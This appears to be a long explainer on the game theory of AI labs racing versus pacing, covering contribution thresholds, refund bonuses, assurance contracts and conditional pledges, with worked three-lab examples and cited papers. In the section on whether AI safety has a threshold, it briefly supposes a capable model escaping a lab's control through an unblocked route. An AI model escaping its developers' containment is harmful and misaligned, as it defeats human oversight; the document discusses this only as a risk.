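This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the firms can react to each other and each promises to race forever as soon as the other speeds up, a firm can no longer get 0.417 by racing, because its rival won't keep pacing. It has to choose between 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, so it paces. The threat is credible because a firm whose rival is racing does better by racing too.

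Whether this works depends on the hazard. There are two cutoffs, which are 0.5 and 1.0 in the example:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is the only one of the two patterns that can last. This cutoff is the profit growth that firms give up by pacing together. If the danger is smaller than that, both firms prefer a race, and there is nothing for a pledge between them to fix, whatever the public might think.
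- Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, the profit growth a firm gives up by pacing alone, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm that is ahead sets the level of danger by itself, and it would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

The middle range leaves the most room for coordination. Firms that expect a race will race, and neither can escape by slowing down alone, but the same firms would keep pacing if they expected each other to. A reciprocal pledge could move them from the first expectation to the second without outside enforcement.

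They can't wait too long, however. Once the firms are far enough above the safe level, a pause would mean too much lost growth and continued danger, so they keep racing. In the example, two firms that leave the safe level at full speed reach this point after about 12% of the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less speed to do it. If the safe level rose at three quarters of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a hazard of 0.9 would be well inside the range where constant racing is not an equilibrium. Greater patience can also help, since the worst dangers of a race come later.

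### Why reacting works here

In Han and colleagues' short race, copying an unsafe rival achieves nothing, because a half-step lead in the first round is enough to win an enormous prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a firm that gets slightly ahead earns slightly more, and its rival responds before the lead can grow.

Graded effort helps if the rewards are graded too and rivals have time to respond to each other's moves. The freedom to choose intermediate amounts does not make the difference, since the example needs only two speeds, racing and pacing. Armstrong and colleagues let teams choose any level of safety and still get a race to the bottom, because whoever is ahead at the end takes the whole prize.

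Frontier labs seem to have features of both kinds of model. They earn revenue throughout the race, and customers can switch to a model that arrives later, so a lab can usually recover from being a month behind. But if AI does more and more of the research, a small lead might grow too quickly for a rival to respond, and the winner-takes-all models would then fit better. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know exactly where the safe level is. Real labs disagree about that, so a lab could move at a pace it considers reasonable and still appear to a rival to have broken its commitment.

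### Hidden progress

Labs use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice immediately that a lab has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before a new model becomes public and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that secretly races during the delay gains a lead of (1 − g) times the delay's length, and it keeps that lead after its rival finds out and starts racing too.

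If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, firms can then sustain pacing however long the delay is. Below that cutoff, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough, and the limit depends on the hazard. With the values used above, the limit is about 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6, which is nearer the lower cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company.

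Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, find that information can increase risk. In their model, two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread between 0 and 2 choose full safety if they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If all capabilities are public, the average risk of disaster is 42 percent. But those teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, so they learn only how close the race is, and a leader with a close rival cuts safety. Information becomes useful when a lab can act on what it sees, as it can under a conditional commitment.

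Even then, quicker detection is not always better. *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies firms that decide when to stop development for good. It opens with a January 2026 discussion in which Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would prefer that.

In this model too, when the danger is high relative to the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, the race always ends before long. If detection is slow, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium, because a firm that stops loses ground for a long time before its rival finds out. Faster detection shortens that period, but it also tempts each firm to wait for proof that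 the other has stopped. If each firm is moderately unsure whether the other would ever stop, a modest improvement in monitoring can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop at once, and only a larger improvement restores it.

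## What a threshold changes in theory

A contribution threshold affects labs more directly than the freedom to choose any level of safety, which does not by itself stop them from racing. When total effort only just meets the threshold, a small cut by one lab can eliminate the whole benefit for every lab.

Suppose three labs each choose how much effort to put into safety, and each unit of effort uses resources worth 1 to the lab. Each lab gains 6 if their total effort reaches 9, and otherwise gains nothing and has wasted its effort. Reaching the threshold takes resources worth 9 and gains the labs 18 in total.

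### Free riding with a threshold

If no lab is making any effort, none can gain by starting alone, because it would have to put in 9 units of effort for a benefit worth 6. Zero effort is therefore an equilibrium, and so is an effort of 3 by each lab. In the second equilibrium each lab has a net gain of 3, and a lab that cut its effort would lose the benefit of 6 to save at most 3 units of effort.

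The labs can also divide the work unequally. If they contribute efforts of 5, 4 and 0, their net gains are 1, 2 and 6. The lab contributing 5 would gain nothing if it stopped, so it continues, and the lab contributing 0 free rides. Any division of exactly 9 is an equilibrium as long as no lab contributes more than 6. So a threshold doesn't rule out free riding, and the labs may fail to agree on which of them free rides.

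If there is no threshold and each unit of effort returns 0.67 to every lab, a total of 9 units is still worth 6 to each lab. But a lab gives up 1 for each unit it contributes and gets back only 0.67, whatever the others do. Zero effort is therefore each lab's dominant strategy, even though each unit is worth 2 to the three labs combined.

| | No threshold | Threshold of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab chooses 0 or 3 | Zero is dominant, since an effort of 3 returns 2 | Two equilibria: all choose 0 or all choose 3 |
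| Each lab chooses any amount | Zero is dominant, since each unit returns 0.67 | Zero, 3 each, or any other division of 9 in which no lab pays more than 6 |

A threshold turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, whether labs choose how much effort to make or only whether to make it. Without a threshold, labs would still be expected to underinvest even if they could vary their effort. If the first few units of effort were worthwhile for a single lab, some lab would make them, but it would stop far short of the level the labs would choose jointly.

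In *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) analysed the case in which each player makes a fixed contribution or none. They found an equilibrium in which exactly the efficient number of players contribute. In the example, all three labs would contribute, but if the threshold were 6, two would contribute and one would free ride. A lab can therefore free ride at a threshold even when contributions are fixed, though there are many more ways to share the cost when contributions can vary.

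### Why one big step works better than many small ones

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, model people contributing any amount towards something that is either built or not, such as a streetlight. If the collector refunds contributions when the total falls short, and people avoid choices that are never better than some alternative, the streetlight gets built whenever it is worth its cost to the group. The result assumes that everyone knows how much the light is worth to everyone else.

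The jump in benefit is essential. If a small cut in effort caused only a small loss of benefit, each member would gain by making the cut, as in the version without a threshold.

In the three-lab example, suppose the benefit arrives in three steps, with each lab gaining 2 when total effort reaches 3, 6 and 9. A total of 9 is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one lab must be contributing 3 or more, and it could cut its effort by 3 and lose only one step, worth 2. The most the labs can sustain is 6, with each contributing 2. With nine steps worth 0.67 each, the most they can sustain is 2, and this total shrinks towards zero as the steps get smaller.

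To fund several streetlights, Bagnoli and Lipman propose collecting money for one at a time and stopping as soon as a round falls short. An agreement among labs could work the same way, with a series of joint targets that each take effect only if the previous one was met. With three steps, each lab would pay 1 per round and gain 2, and a lab that held back would also lose the gains from later rounds.

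### Taking turns

Labs that can contribute any amount can also spread their contributions over time. Suppose each lab contributes 0.5 a month for six months, and all of them stop if the total falls behind schedule. A lab whose rivals fall short in the first month loses 0.5 instead of the 3 it would lose if it contributed everything at once. In the last month, each lab only has to contribute another 0.5 to secure a benefit of 6, so it has a strong incentive to finish.

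Without a threshold, the same plan fails. A lab would get back only 0.33 from contributing the last 0.5, so no lab would contribute it. Because the labs can foresee this, a threat to stop in the last month gives them no reason to contribute in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first.

*Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* (Marx and Matthews, 2000) analyses repeated contributions to a shared project when each player sees only the total so far. There are equilibria in which the players essentially complete the project, provided they have enough time, want similar things, and are patient or can respond quickly. Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007) found higher contributions over several rounds than in one. They note that in this theory, extra rounds help only if completing the project brings a jump in benefit.

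The order in which labs commit affects who pays. If three labs choose one after another, the last will pay whatever remains, as long as it is less than 6. The second lab therefore needs to pay only slightly more than 3, and the first can pay nothing. The labs reach the threshold, but the last one hardly gains.

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) shows how a treaty could use this advantage. In its model, countries that join commit before those that stay out. If one of the three labs refused to join a similar agreement, the other two could commit to a combined total of slightly more than 3. The outsider would then have to pay almost 6, instead of the 3 it would have paid by joining, or lose the benefit. But if the outsider could convince the others that it would never pay anything, they would do best to pay 4.5 each and let it free ride.

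### When the labs are also rivals

So far, a lab's effort has cost it only what it spends. Now suppose the labs also compete for a commercial prize. A lab's expected prize rises by r for each unit its effort is below its rivals' average, and falls by r for each unit above. These changes sum to zero across the labs, so the labs as a group still gain 9 by reaching the threshold.

If all three labs make an effort of 3, none has an edge and each gains 3 on net. A lab that drops to zero loses the benefit of 6 but saves its effort and gains 3r in expected prize, so it ends up with 3r. A smaller cut would also lose the 6 but save less effort. The equal division therefore holds only if r is at most 1.

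Rivalry in effect raises a lab's loss from each unit of effort from 1 to 1 + r, so a lab will contribute at most 6/(1 + r). A lab contributing 5 will keep doing so only if r is at most 0.2. As rivalry grows, the unequal divisions disappear first and the equal one last. When r is above 1, zero effort is the only equilibrium, and the labs are back in a dilemma despite the threshold.

A more serious danger can offset this. If reaching the threshold were worth 60 to each lab instead of 6, the equal division would survive until r reached 19. The size of the danger matters here because a lab at a threshold can prevent the disaster, provided the others do their part. It makes no difference in Tan's model of two players deciding whether to deploy AGI, because a player that holds back can't prevent the disaster.

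### When nobody knows where the threshold is

The labs may know that a threshold exists without knowing where it is. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 7 and 11. Within that range, each extra unit of effort raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points, which is worth 1.5 units to each lab, more than the one unit contributed. So the labs can sustain a total of 11, which guarantees success. Each contributes 3.67, for a net gain of 2.33. If one lab dropped to zero, the total would fall to 7.33 and the chance of success to 8 percent, which would be worth only 0.5 to that lab.

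If the threshold may be anywhere between 4 and 14, each extra unit of effort in that range raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. That is worth 0.6 to a lab, which is less than the effort is worth, so any lab contributing to a total in that range would gain by cutting back. A total below 4 achieves nothing, and effort beyond 14 is wasted, so the only stable outcome is that no lab makes any effort. Yet an extra unit is worth 1.8 to the three labs together, and they would all be better off with a total of 14 than with none.

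The dividing line is a range 6 wide, where an extra unit is worth exactly what it costs. The table shows how effort changes as the range widens.

| Possible thresholds | Value of an extra unit to one lab | Total the labs would choose jointly | Highest total in equilibrium | Each lab's gain in that equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 9 | – | 9 | 9 | 3.00 |
| 7 to 11 | 1.5 | 11 | 11 | 2.33 |
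| 6 to 12 | 1.0 | 12 | 12 | 2.00 |
| 4 to 14 | 0.6 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Labs do more when they are slightly uncertain about the threshold, to leave a safety margin, but do nothing when they are too uncertain. McBride (2006), in *Discrete public goods under threshold uncertainty*, finds a similar pattern for yes-or-no contributions. More uncertainty raises contributions if the shared benefit is valuable enough. In the 2004 working version, McBride explains that a player contributes if the chance of being pivotal, meaning that their contribution decides whether the group succeeds, is greater than the cost of contributing divided by the value of success. A wider range of possible thresholds makes a very high threshold more likely, so a player can be pivotal even when many others contribute. But the chance of being pivotal is smaller, so it justifies the cost only if success is worth a lot.

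The labs here do better when they can choose any amount of effort. If they could choose only 0 or 3, their total could be at most 9. With a threshold between 7 and 11, that would give them an even chance of success, worth 3 to each lab, which is exactly what each would have contributed. Labs that can choose any amount can raise the total to 11, the top of that range. But Nitzan and Romano's *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* (1990) finds that people who can contribute any amount still often provide too little when the threshold is uncertain, and always do when it is uncertain enough.

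An evenly spread threshold is also a favourable case because it has a definite upper limit, so the labs can aim for 11 and know that it will be enough. If the likely thresholds tailed off gradually, the labs would have no such target. Each lab would stop when an extra unit raised the chance of success by less than a sixth, while the labs together would want to continue until it raised the chance by less than an eighteenth.

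Barrett shows how severe the effect can be with more players. In one example, 20 countries must cut emissions by a total of 600 to avoid a catastrophe. If they know this figure exactly, they can coordinate on avoiding the catastrophe when each would lose at least 421 from it. If the threshold could be anywhere from 590 to 610, each must stand to lose at least 8,703. If the countries decided jointly, the loss that would justify avoiding the catastrophe would rise only from 50 to 55. Barrett and Dannenberg later tested the predicted dividing line in the laboratory.

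Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be has no such effect in Barrett's model. If the three labs cared only about the average payoff and thought success was equally likely to be worth 2 or 10, they would behave as if it were worth 6. Learning how much safety effort is enough would therefore be more useful for sustaining a pledge than learning how bad the catastrophe would be.

Rivalry and uncertainty also make each other's effects worse. The equal division holds until r reaches 1 if the threshold is known, but only until r reaches 0.5 if the threshold is known only to lie between 7 and 11, because a lab then gains 1.5 from an extra unit of effort and gives up 1 + r.

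### Whether AI safety has a threshold

The best case for a natural threshold is probably containment, which means keeping a dangerous model from being stolen or getting out of a lab's control. If a lab blocks nine of ten escape routes, a capable model may find the tenth, so the first nine safeguards could provide little protection without the last. Fudenberg and Koh's main example has a similarly sharp boundary, since danger appears as soon as the leading firm passes the safe level of capability.

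A minimum standard of containment applies to each lab separately, so safety depends on the effort of the least careful lab rather than the total effort of all labs. One lab can't make up for a rival's poor security by doubling its own. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) makes the related point that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, other developers might still deploy dangerous capabilities.

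Pledges are less vulnerable to free riding when the outcome depends on the lab that makes the least effort. Suppose each of the three labs gains 6 only if every lab makes an effort of at least 3. Efforts of 5, 4 and 0 then fail, so no lab can free ride. The labs don't need a threshold for this. If each lab gains twice the lowest effort among the three, a lab that cuts its effort one unit below the common level saves 1 and loses 2. Any common level of effort is then an equilibrium, including zero. But a single careless lab outside the agreement makes everyone else's effort useless.

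Each lab adds some risk of its own, so overall safety is unlikely to depend only on the least careful lab. Suppose one of three labs can raise its chance of avoiding a disaster from 50 to 90 percent. If both rivals are already at 90 percent, this raises the chance that all three avoid one by 32 percentage points. If both rivals are at 50 percent, the gain is only 10 points. Safety effort is then worth more to a lab when its rivals are careful, which makes a reciprocal pledge more attractive. But if careless labs had a 99 percent chance of avoiding a disaster and careful ones 99.9 percent, a lab's effort would be worth almost the same whatever its rivals did. The weakest-link argument is therefore strong only if careless labs are very dangerous.

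Much safety work may have no threshold. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) assumes that the chance of AGI being safe rises smoothly with the time spent on safety research before deployment, following the formula 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time and λ the rate of learning. If the first year of research brings the chance to 50 percent, the second brings it to 75 and the third to 87.5. Each year adds less than the one before, and there is no point at which the chance suddenly jumps.

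In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, risk also falls smoothly as safety knowledge grows, but the labs' behaviour can still change abruptly. When safety work is more effective than in the baseline, labs race faster, which cancels roughly 26 to 34 percent of the gain. When it is only three quarters as effective as in the baseline, they jump from putting 50 percent of their compute into capability research to 95 percent, and the risk of catastrophe rises from 75 to 89 percent. So if labs suddenly behaved worse, that would not be evidence that safety itself has a threshold. Neither model shows that safety has no threshold, since both assume a smooth curve instead of deriving it from data.

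The shape of the curve may depend on how safeguards fail. Suppose a lab has three safeguards, each with a 20 percent chance of failing. If they fail independently, adding them one at a time cuts the chance that all fail from 20 percent to 4 percent and then to 0.8 percent. If they all fail for the same reason, the second and third add nothing, and the risk stays at 20 percent until the lab finds a safeguard without that weakness. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that such shared weaknesses are much more worrying than those specific to one technique. It also notes that some techniques may work only up to a certain level of AI capability. The amount of safety effort needed could then jump as models improve, at a point nobody can identify in advance.

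Parts of AI safety may well have thresholds, but labs would have to know roughly where they are to coordinate around them. In the three-lab example, coordination fails if the labs can't place the threshold within a third of its expected value either way. The effort needed to make advanced AI safe probably can't be estimated that precisely.

### Thresholds written into an agreement

Barrett calls a natural threshold "a gift from Mother Nature". Parties without one can write a threshold into their agreement, and they will at least know exactly where it is. In the case where the natural threshold may be anywhere from 4 to 14, zero effort is the only equilibrium. The three labs could instead agree to a total effort of 14, shared equally and binding only if all of them sign. Each lab would gain 1.33 if all three signed and nothing if any refused.

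A lab might still refuse if it expected the others to go ahead anyway. Here they wouldn't, because a total of 14 would require an effort of 7 from each of them for a benefit of 6, and a smaller total would also leave them worse off than doing nothing. But without a natural threshold, the two remaining labs would each gain 1 by making an effort of 3. The lab that refused would get 4 from their work, compared with 3 if it signed. Requiring all three to sign would then work only if the other two were truly prepared to give up their gain when one refused.

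A written threshold also does not stop a lab from breaking its promise once the agreement is in force. If the natural threshold is exactly 9, a lab that breaks a promise to pay 3 saves that amount but causes the disaster and loses 6. If the natural threshold may be anywhere from 4 to 14, a lab that breaks a promise to pay 4.67 loses only 2.8 in expected benefit, so it gains by cheating unless the penalty is at least 1.87.

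The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, created its own penalty through trade restrictions. Barrett credits part of the treaty's success to these restrictions, which turned what would ordinarily have been a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. He also jokingly suggests that countries could solve climate change by building a doomsday machine that would trigger a catastrophe once greenhouse gases reached a specified level.

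## How refunds, bonuses and conditional pledges work in theory

With a threshold, each lab knows how much total effort is needed, but not whether the others will contribute enough. In the earlier example, three labs each gain 6 if their total effort reaches 9. A lab might do nothing because it fears the others will do too little and its own effort will be wasted, or because it hopes they will reach 9 without it.

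The economist Alex Tabarrok shows that free riding and the fear that a project won't be finished are separate problems. In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998), he imagines a town that needs a dike six feet high to hold back a flood. Even if nobody in the town would ever knowingly free ride, they might all stay at home, because they don't want to work on a dike that will never be finished.

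### What a refund does

Fundraisers can address the fear of waste by promising a refund. Under a provision point mechanism, the fundraiser supplies a shared good only if contributions reach a stated total, and usually returns the money if they don't. If we treat the labs' effort as money for now, a lab that pledges 3 while the others pledge nothing gets its 3 back.

The refund does not stop a lab from hoping that others will pay. Contributions of 5, 4 and 0 are still an equilibrium, and so is zero from everyone. If its two rivals pledge nothing, a lab gets back any pledge it would find worth making. Pledges of 1 each are also an equilibrium, because a lab would have to raise its own to 7 for a benefit of 6. If signing has even a small cost, such as legal fees, a lab that expects the pledges to fall short does best not to sign. Ruling out these outcomes requires Bagnoli and Lipman's extra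 assumption about how people choose.

The collector also has to decide what to do with any excess. If the three labs pledge 4 each, the total is 12, and a proportional rebate returns 1 to each of them. The rebate makes it cheaper for a lab to pledge a little extra in case a rival falls short. When the others have pledged 6, raising a pledge from 3 to 4 costs a lab 1 without a rebate and 0.6 with one. But a lab that is sure of the others' pledges still gains by reducing its own until the total is exactly 9.

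### Paying labs when the pledge fails

Now suppose an outside sponsor adds a 20 percent refund bonus. If the total falls short of 9, each lab gets its pledge back plus 20 percent. If the total reaches 9, the sponsor pays nothing.

The only possible equilibrium total is now exactly 9. Zero is no longer an equilibrium, because a lab that pledged 3 alone would get back 3.6. At any other total below 9, a lab could pledge slightly more, keep the total below 9 and collect a larger bonus. At any total above 9, a lab could trim its pledge without losing the benefit.

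When pledges total 9, a lab that pays x gains 6 − x. If it cut its pledge slightly, the project would fail and it would collect a bonus of about 0.2x. It therefore keeps its pledge only if 6 − x is at least 0.2x, which means x is at most 5. The table shows how this limit changes with the size of the bonus.

| Bonus as a share of each pledge | Most the sponsor could owe | Most a lab will pay | Least a lab can pay if the total is 9 |
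|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | 0 (and the project may fail) |
| 20% | 1.8 | 5 | 0 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 100% | 9 | 3 | 3 |

So a 20 percent bonus gets the project funded but still lets one lab free ride on the other two. A bonus of more than a third prevents this, because no two labs will then pay the whole 9 between them. Above 100 percent there is no equilibrium, because each lab wants the total to get as close to 9 as possible without reaching it.

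*The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* (Zubrickas, 2014) introduced this kind of bonus. The sponsor sets aside a fixed pool and divides it in proportion to the pledges, so a pool of 1.8 gives each contributor roughly 20 percent of its pledge when the total is just under 9. *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (2016) restates the theorem that each contributor pays at most its own value multiplied by target/(target + pool).

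With the right pool, the mechanism can also share the cost fairly. Suppose reaching the threshold is worth 8, 6 and 4 to the three labs. With a pool of 9, each will pay at most half its value, so they can reach the threshold of 9 only by paying 4, 3 and 2. But this is the largest pool that works, because it equals the project's net value (18 − 9). A sponsor who overestimated the project's value to the labs could set too large a pool and leave them with no equilibrium.

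The bonus has to come from outside the group, because if the labs had to finance it themselves, they would free ride on the bonus instead of the project. Suppose they financed it with deposits of 0.6 each, which they would get back if the total reached 9. A lab that refused to pay the deposit could leave the other two to reach 9 with 4.5 each, and it would gain 6 without contributing anything.

In equilibrium the sponsor never pays the refund bonuses. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) compares them to deposit insurance, which seldom has to pay out because it prevents bank runs. But the paper also points out that contributors can fail to coordinate on one of the many combinations of pledges that would reach the target. If two labs each pledge 4 because each thinks the other will pledge 5, and the third pledges nothing, the total of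 8 misses the target and the sponsor owes 1.6 in bonuses.

Contributors may also pledge too late. If the bonus is the same size whenever they pledge, they have no reason to pledge early, and everyone may wait until the deadline, as *Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs* (2019) warns. Cason and colleagues suggest paying the bonus only on pledges made in the first half of the campaign. In theory this still rules out equilibria in which the project is certain to fail, and it worked well in their laboratory experiment.

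### Making it best to sign whatever the others do

Tabarrok's earlier version, the dominant assurance contract, offers each person a yes-or-no choice. An entrepreneur names a price, a bonus and the number of people who must accept. If enough accept, each pays the price and the entrepreneur supplies the good. Otherwise the entrepreneur pays the bonus to everyone who accepted.

Suppose all three labs must accept, the price is 3 and the bonus is 0.5. The table compares a lab's net gain with what it would get from a refund alone.

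| Other labs that accept | Refund only: accept | Refund only: refuse | Bonus of 0.5: accept | Bonus of 0.5: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The bonus only has to exceed the cost of signing to make accepting a dominant strategy. A lab then doesn't have to guess what its rivals will do. This is a stronger result than Zubrickas's, where a lab still has to guess how its rivals will divide the cost.

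The result depends on requiring every lab to accept. If two acceptances were enough and each accepting lab contributed 4.5, a lab that expected both rivals to accept would get 6 by refusing and 1.5 by accepting. In equilibrium, two labs would then accept and one would free ride.

The entrepreneur earns a profit in return for taking on the risk of having to pay bonuses. At a price just under 6, the three labs would pay almost 18 for something that costs 9. Tabarrok expects competition between entrepreneurs to push the price down towards 3.

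All this assumes that the entrepreneur knows how much people value the good. Tabarrok also considers a case where many people have private values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the good costs nothing to produce. The most profitable contract then requires about half of them to accept, and it succeeds only half the time, even though supplying the good would always be worthwhile. The contract nearly always succeeds if people's values are close together. A forum post, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues that these contracts can't raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who all value the good above some minimum.

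Tabarrok's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) presents refund bonuses as a challenge to the economist Paul Samuelson, who argued in 1954 that no decentralised system of prices could provide public goods optimally. Samuelson worried that people would understate what a good is worth to them. The 1998 paper sets that problem aside and deals only with getting people to contribute, so the challenge seems to merit some caution. A sponsor would face Samuelson's problem with labs, which have a strong incentive to be vague about how much they would give up for safety.

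### Offers that depend on other offers

Someone has to choose the target under a sponsor's rule. Other rules let the parties choose their own conditions and use a formula to calculate what they owe.

The simplest of these mechanisms is matching. In Guttman's *Understanding Collective Action* (1978), players first announce how much they will add for each unit that others contribute, and then choose their own direct contributions. Take the three-lab example without a threshold, where a lab gives up 1 for each unit of effort it contributes and every lab gets back 0.67. If two labs each promise to add 0.3 for every unit from the third, one unit from the third lab raises the total by 1.6. The third lab gives up 1 and gets back 1.07, so it contributes. The matching labs also gain, since each gives up 0.3 and gets back 1.07. Guttman shows that identical players can reach the efficient level this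 way. A lab may still hold back its matching offer in the hope that another lab will match more generously.

Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, ask each party for a single number, k, meaning "I will contribute if at least k of us do". The rule finds the largest group whose members' conditions are all met, and that group contributes. Suppose each lab can make an effort of 3 or none, again without a threshold:

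- If all three labs say "at least three", all contribute, and each gains 3. A lab that withdrew would cancel the whole arrangement and lose its 3.
- If two labs say "at least two" and the other says "never", the two contribute and gain 1 each, while the third gains 4.
- If the labs say "at least two", "at least three" and "never", nobody contributes.

The rule thus creates a threshold in a game that had none. But zero contributions is still a Nash equilibrium, because if every lab says "never", no lab can do better by changing only its own answer. The more hopeful result concerns labs that revise their offers over many rounds. It assumes that a lab changes its offer only if it would be no worse off if the others kept theirs, and that it never makes an offer that could leave it contributing in an outcome worse for it than the current one. For example, if all three labs are contributing, a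 lab that softened its condition to "at least two" would risk such an outcome, because if another lab did the same, the third could stop contributing and free ride on them.

Reischmann and Oechssler prove that under these assumptions every stable outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no party can do better without another doing worse. However, a Pareto efficient outcome may not produce the largest total gain. For example, the outcome in which one lab free rides on the other two is Pareto efficient, because the free rider's gain would fall from 4 to 3 if it joined them, even though the three labs' combined gain would rise from 6 to 9.

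When parties can vary how much effort they contribute, each needs to make two offers, as *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods* (Reischmann, 2015) explains. Suppose three labs have each offered "1 if the total is at least 3", and all would prefer that each contribute 3. If one lab replaced its offer with "3 if the total is at least 9", the other two would offer a total of only 2, so no lab's condition would be met and everyone's effort would drop to zero. If the lab can keep its old offer and add the new one, it risks nothing. Once all three have added the new offer, the total rises from 3 to 9.

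The rule starts by assuming that every lab carries out its larger offer. If only two labs have added the new offer, the total is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. This is less than the 9 that the new offer requires, so those two labs fall back to their smaller offers. The total is then 3, which meets every remaining condition. *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) proves that this version also leads to efficient outcomes under the same assumptions about how people revise their offers.

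These results apply better to negotiations with many rounds than to a single vote. Reischmann suggests that a one-off decision could imitate repeated rounds by running the process five times and using the highest contribution. Labs could similarly exchange draft offers several times before any became binding.

Offers can take different forms. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which each country can pass its own law setting out what it will do in response to others. In the paper's example, country A offers to cut one gigatonne of carbon for every two cut worldwide, up to 10, while B, C and D each offer to cut 8 if the world total is at least 30. Once all four laws are in force, A must cut 10 gigatonnes and the others 8 each, without a treaty. If D never passed its law, the other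 three could reach only 26, so none of them would have to cut anything.

One drawback they mention is that countries already acting unconditionally have less left to offer. Similarly, a lab that had already adopted costly safeguards could have less to bargain with than a careless rival.

### A rule that does not need binding promises

The rules so far decide what each party owes, and something else has to make it pay. Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, drop that requirement. Their players deal with one another indefinitely, can see what everyone contributed in each period, and have already agreed on a target for each player. Whoever falls short owes more in the next period, and the others owe less:

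next obligation = target + factor × (own shortfall − average shortfall)

Suppose each of the three labs has a target of 3 per period, there is no threshold, and the factor is 1.5. If one lab contributes only 2, its shortfall is 1 and the average shortfall is 1/3, so it owes 4 in the next period and the others owe 2.5 each. The lab gained 0.33 by falling short but has to contribute an extra 1. If all three labs meet these obligations, each lab's obligation returns to 3.

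The threat is believable because the total stays at 9 throughout. Under tit for tat, players punish a shortfall by cutting their own contributions, which hurts everyone, so they would all rather forgive the shortfall. Here the punishing players contribute less for the same benefit, so they have no reason to forgive. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, instead added 1.3 times a country's shortfall to its next obligation without reducing anyone else's. In the model, that pushes the total above its best level, so the countries would again be tempted to renegotiate.

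For labs, this would mean that a lab that had moved too fast would have to slow down while the others caught up, which is attractive if rivals can recover lost ground. But the proof also requires the marginal cost of effort to be the same for every player. Trading in emission permits could achieve this for countries, but labs have no such market. The threat of a larger obligation next year also does not deter a lab that expects to win the race this year.

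### From money to development time

A collector can hold money until the total is known and then return it, but a lab that slows down for three months while its rivals continue at full speed cannot get that time back.

A reciprocal pledge can avoid this loss by starting only once enough other labs have joined. Until then, a lab that has pledged gives up nothing, so the delayed start has the same effect as a refund. A rebate is also easy, because the labs can scale down their obligations before anyone begins. If three labs have offered 4 each and the total needed is only 9, each offer shrinks to 3.

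The delayed start protects a lab only against the risk that too few others join. People funding a streetlight know its price, so they can tell from the pledges whether they have enough. Labs may not find out that their combined effort was too small until after they have made it.

The choice of bonus is less obvious. A government or a charitable fund could promise cash to every lab that signed if too few others joined. If each unit in the example stands for $1 billion, a 20 percent bonus would put up to $1.8 billion at risk. A contract that needed all three labs could in theory work with a far smaller bonus, but it would give every lab a veto. Extra computing power would be an awkward bonus, since labs could use it to speed up the race the pledge was supposed to slow.

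Public credit for signing would be cheaper than cash, but it might reward labs for making offers whose conditions will never be met, such as a promise to slow down if every developer in the world does. Cash could similarly reward labs for signing an agreement that none of them wants. Suppose reaching the threshold were worth only 2 to each lab and the price were 3. In Tabarrok's model, two labs would then sign, the third would refuse, and the sponsor would have to pay the two signers.

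Labs could also back a promise about time with a deposit. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) shows that deposits can sustain cooperation even when everyone knows which round will be the last, provided there are enough rounds for the stakes to build up. In the six-month plan without a threshold, each lab gains 0.17 by skipping its last contribution, so losing a deposit of more than 0.17 would outweigh the gain. The deposit has to be larger if the other labs would keep cooperating after one cheats, because the cheat would still benefit from their work.

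A refund bonus rewards a lab for signing an agreement, but it does not give the lab this kind of reason to keep its word, because the bonus is no longer available once the agreement takes effect. This doesn't matter in ordinary fundraising, where the collector already has the money by then. A lab that pledges future restraint still controls whether it follows through, so theorems that treat a pledge as a payment assume away the hardest part, which is getting the lab to comply.

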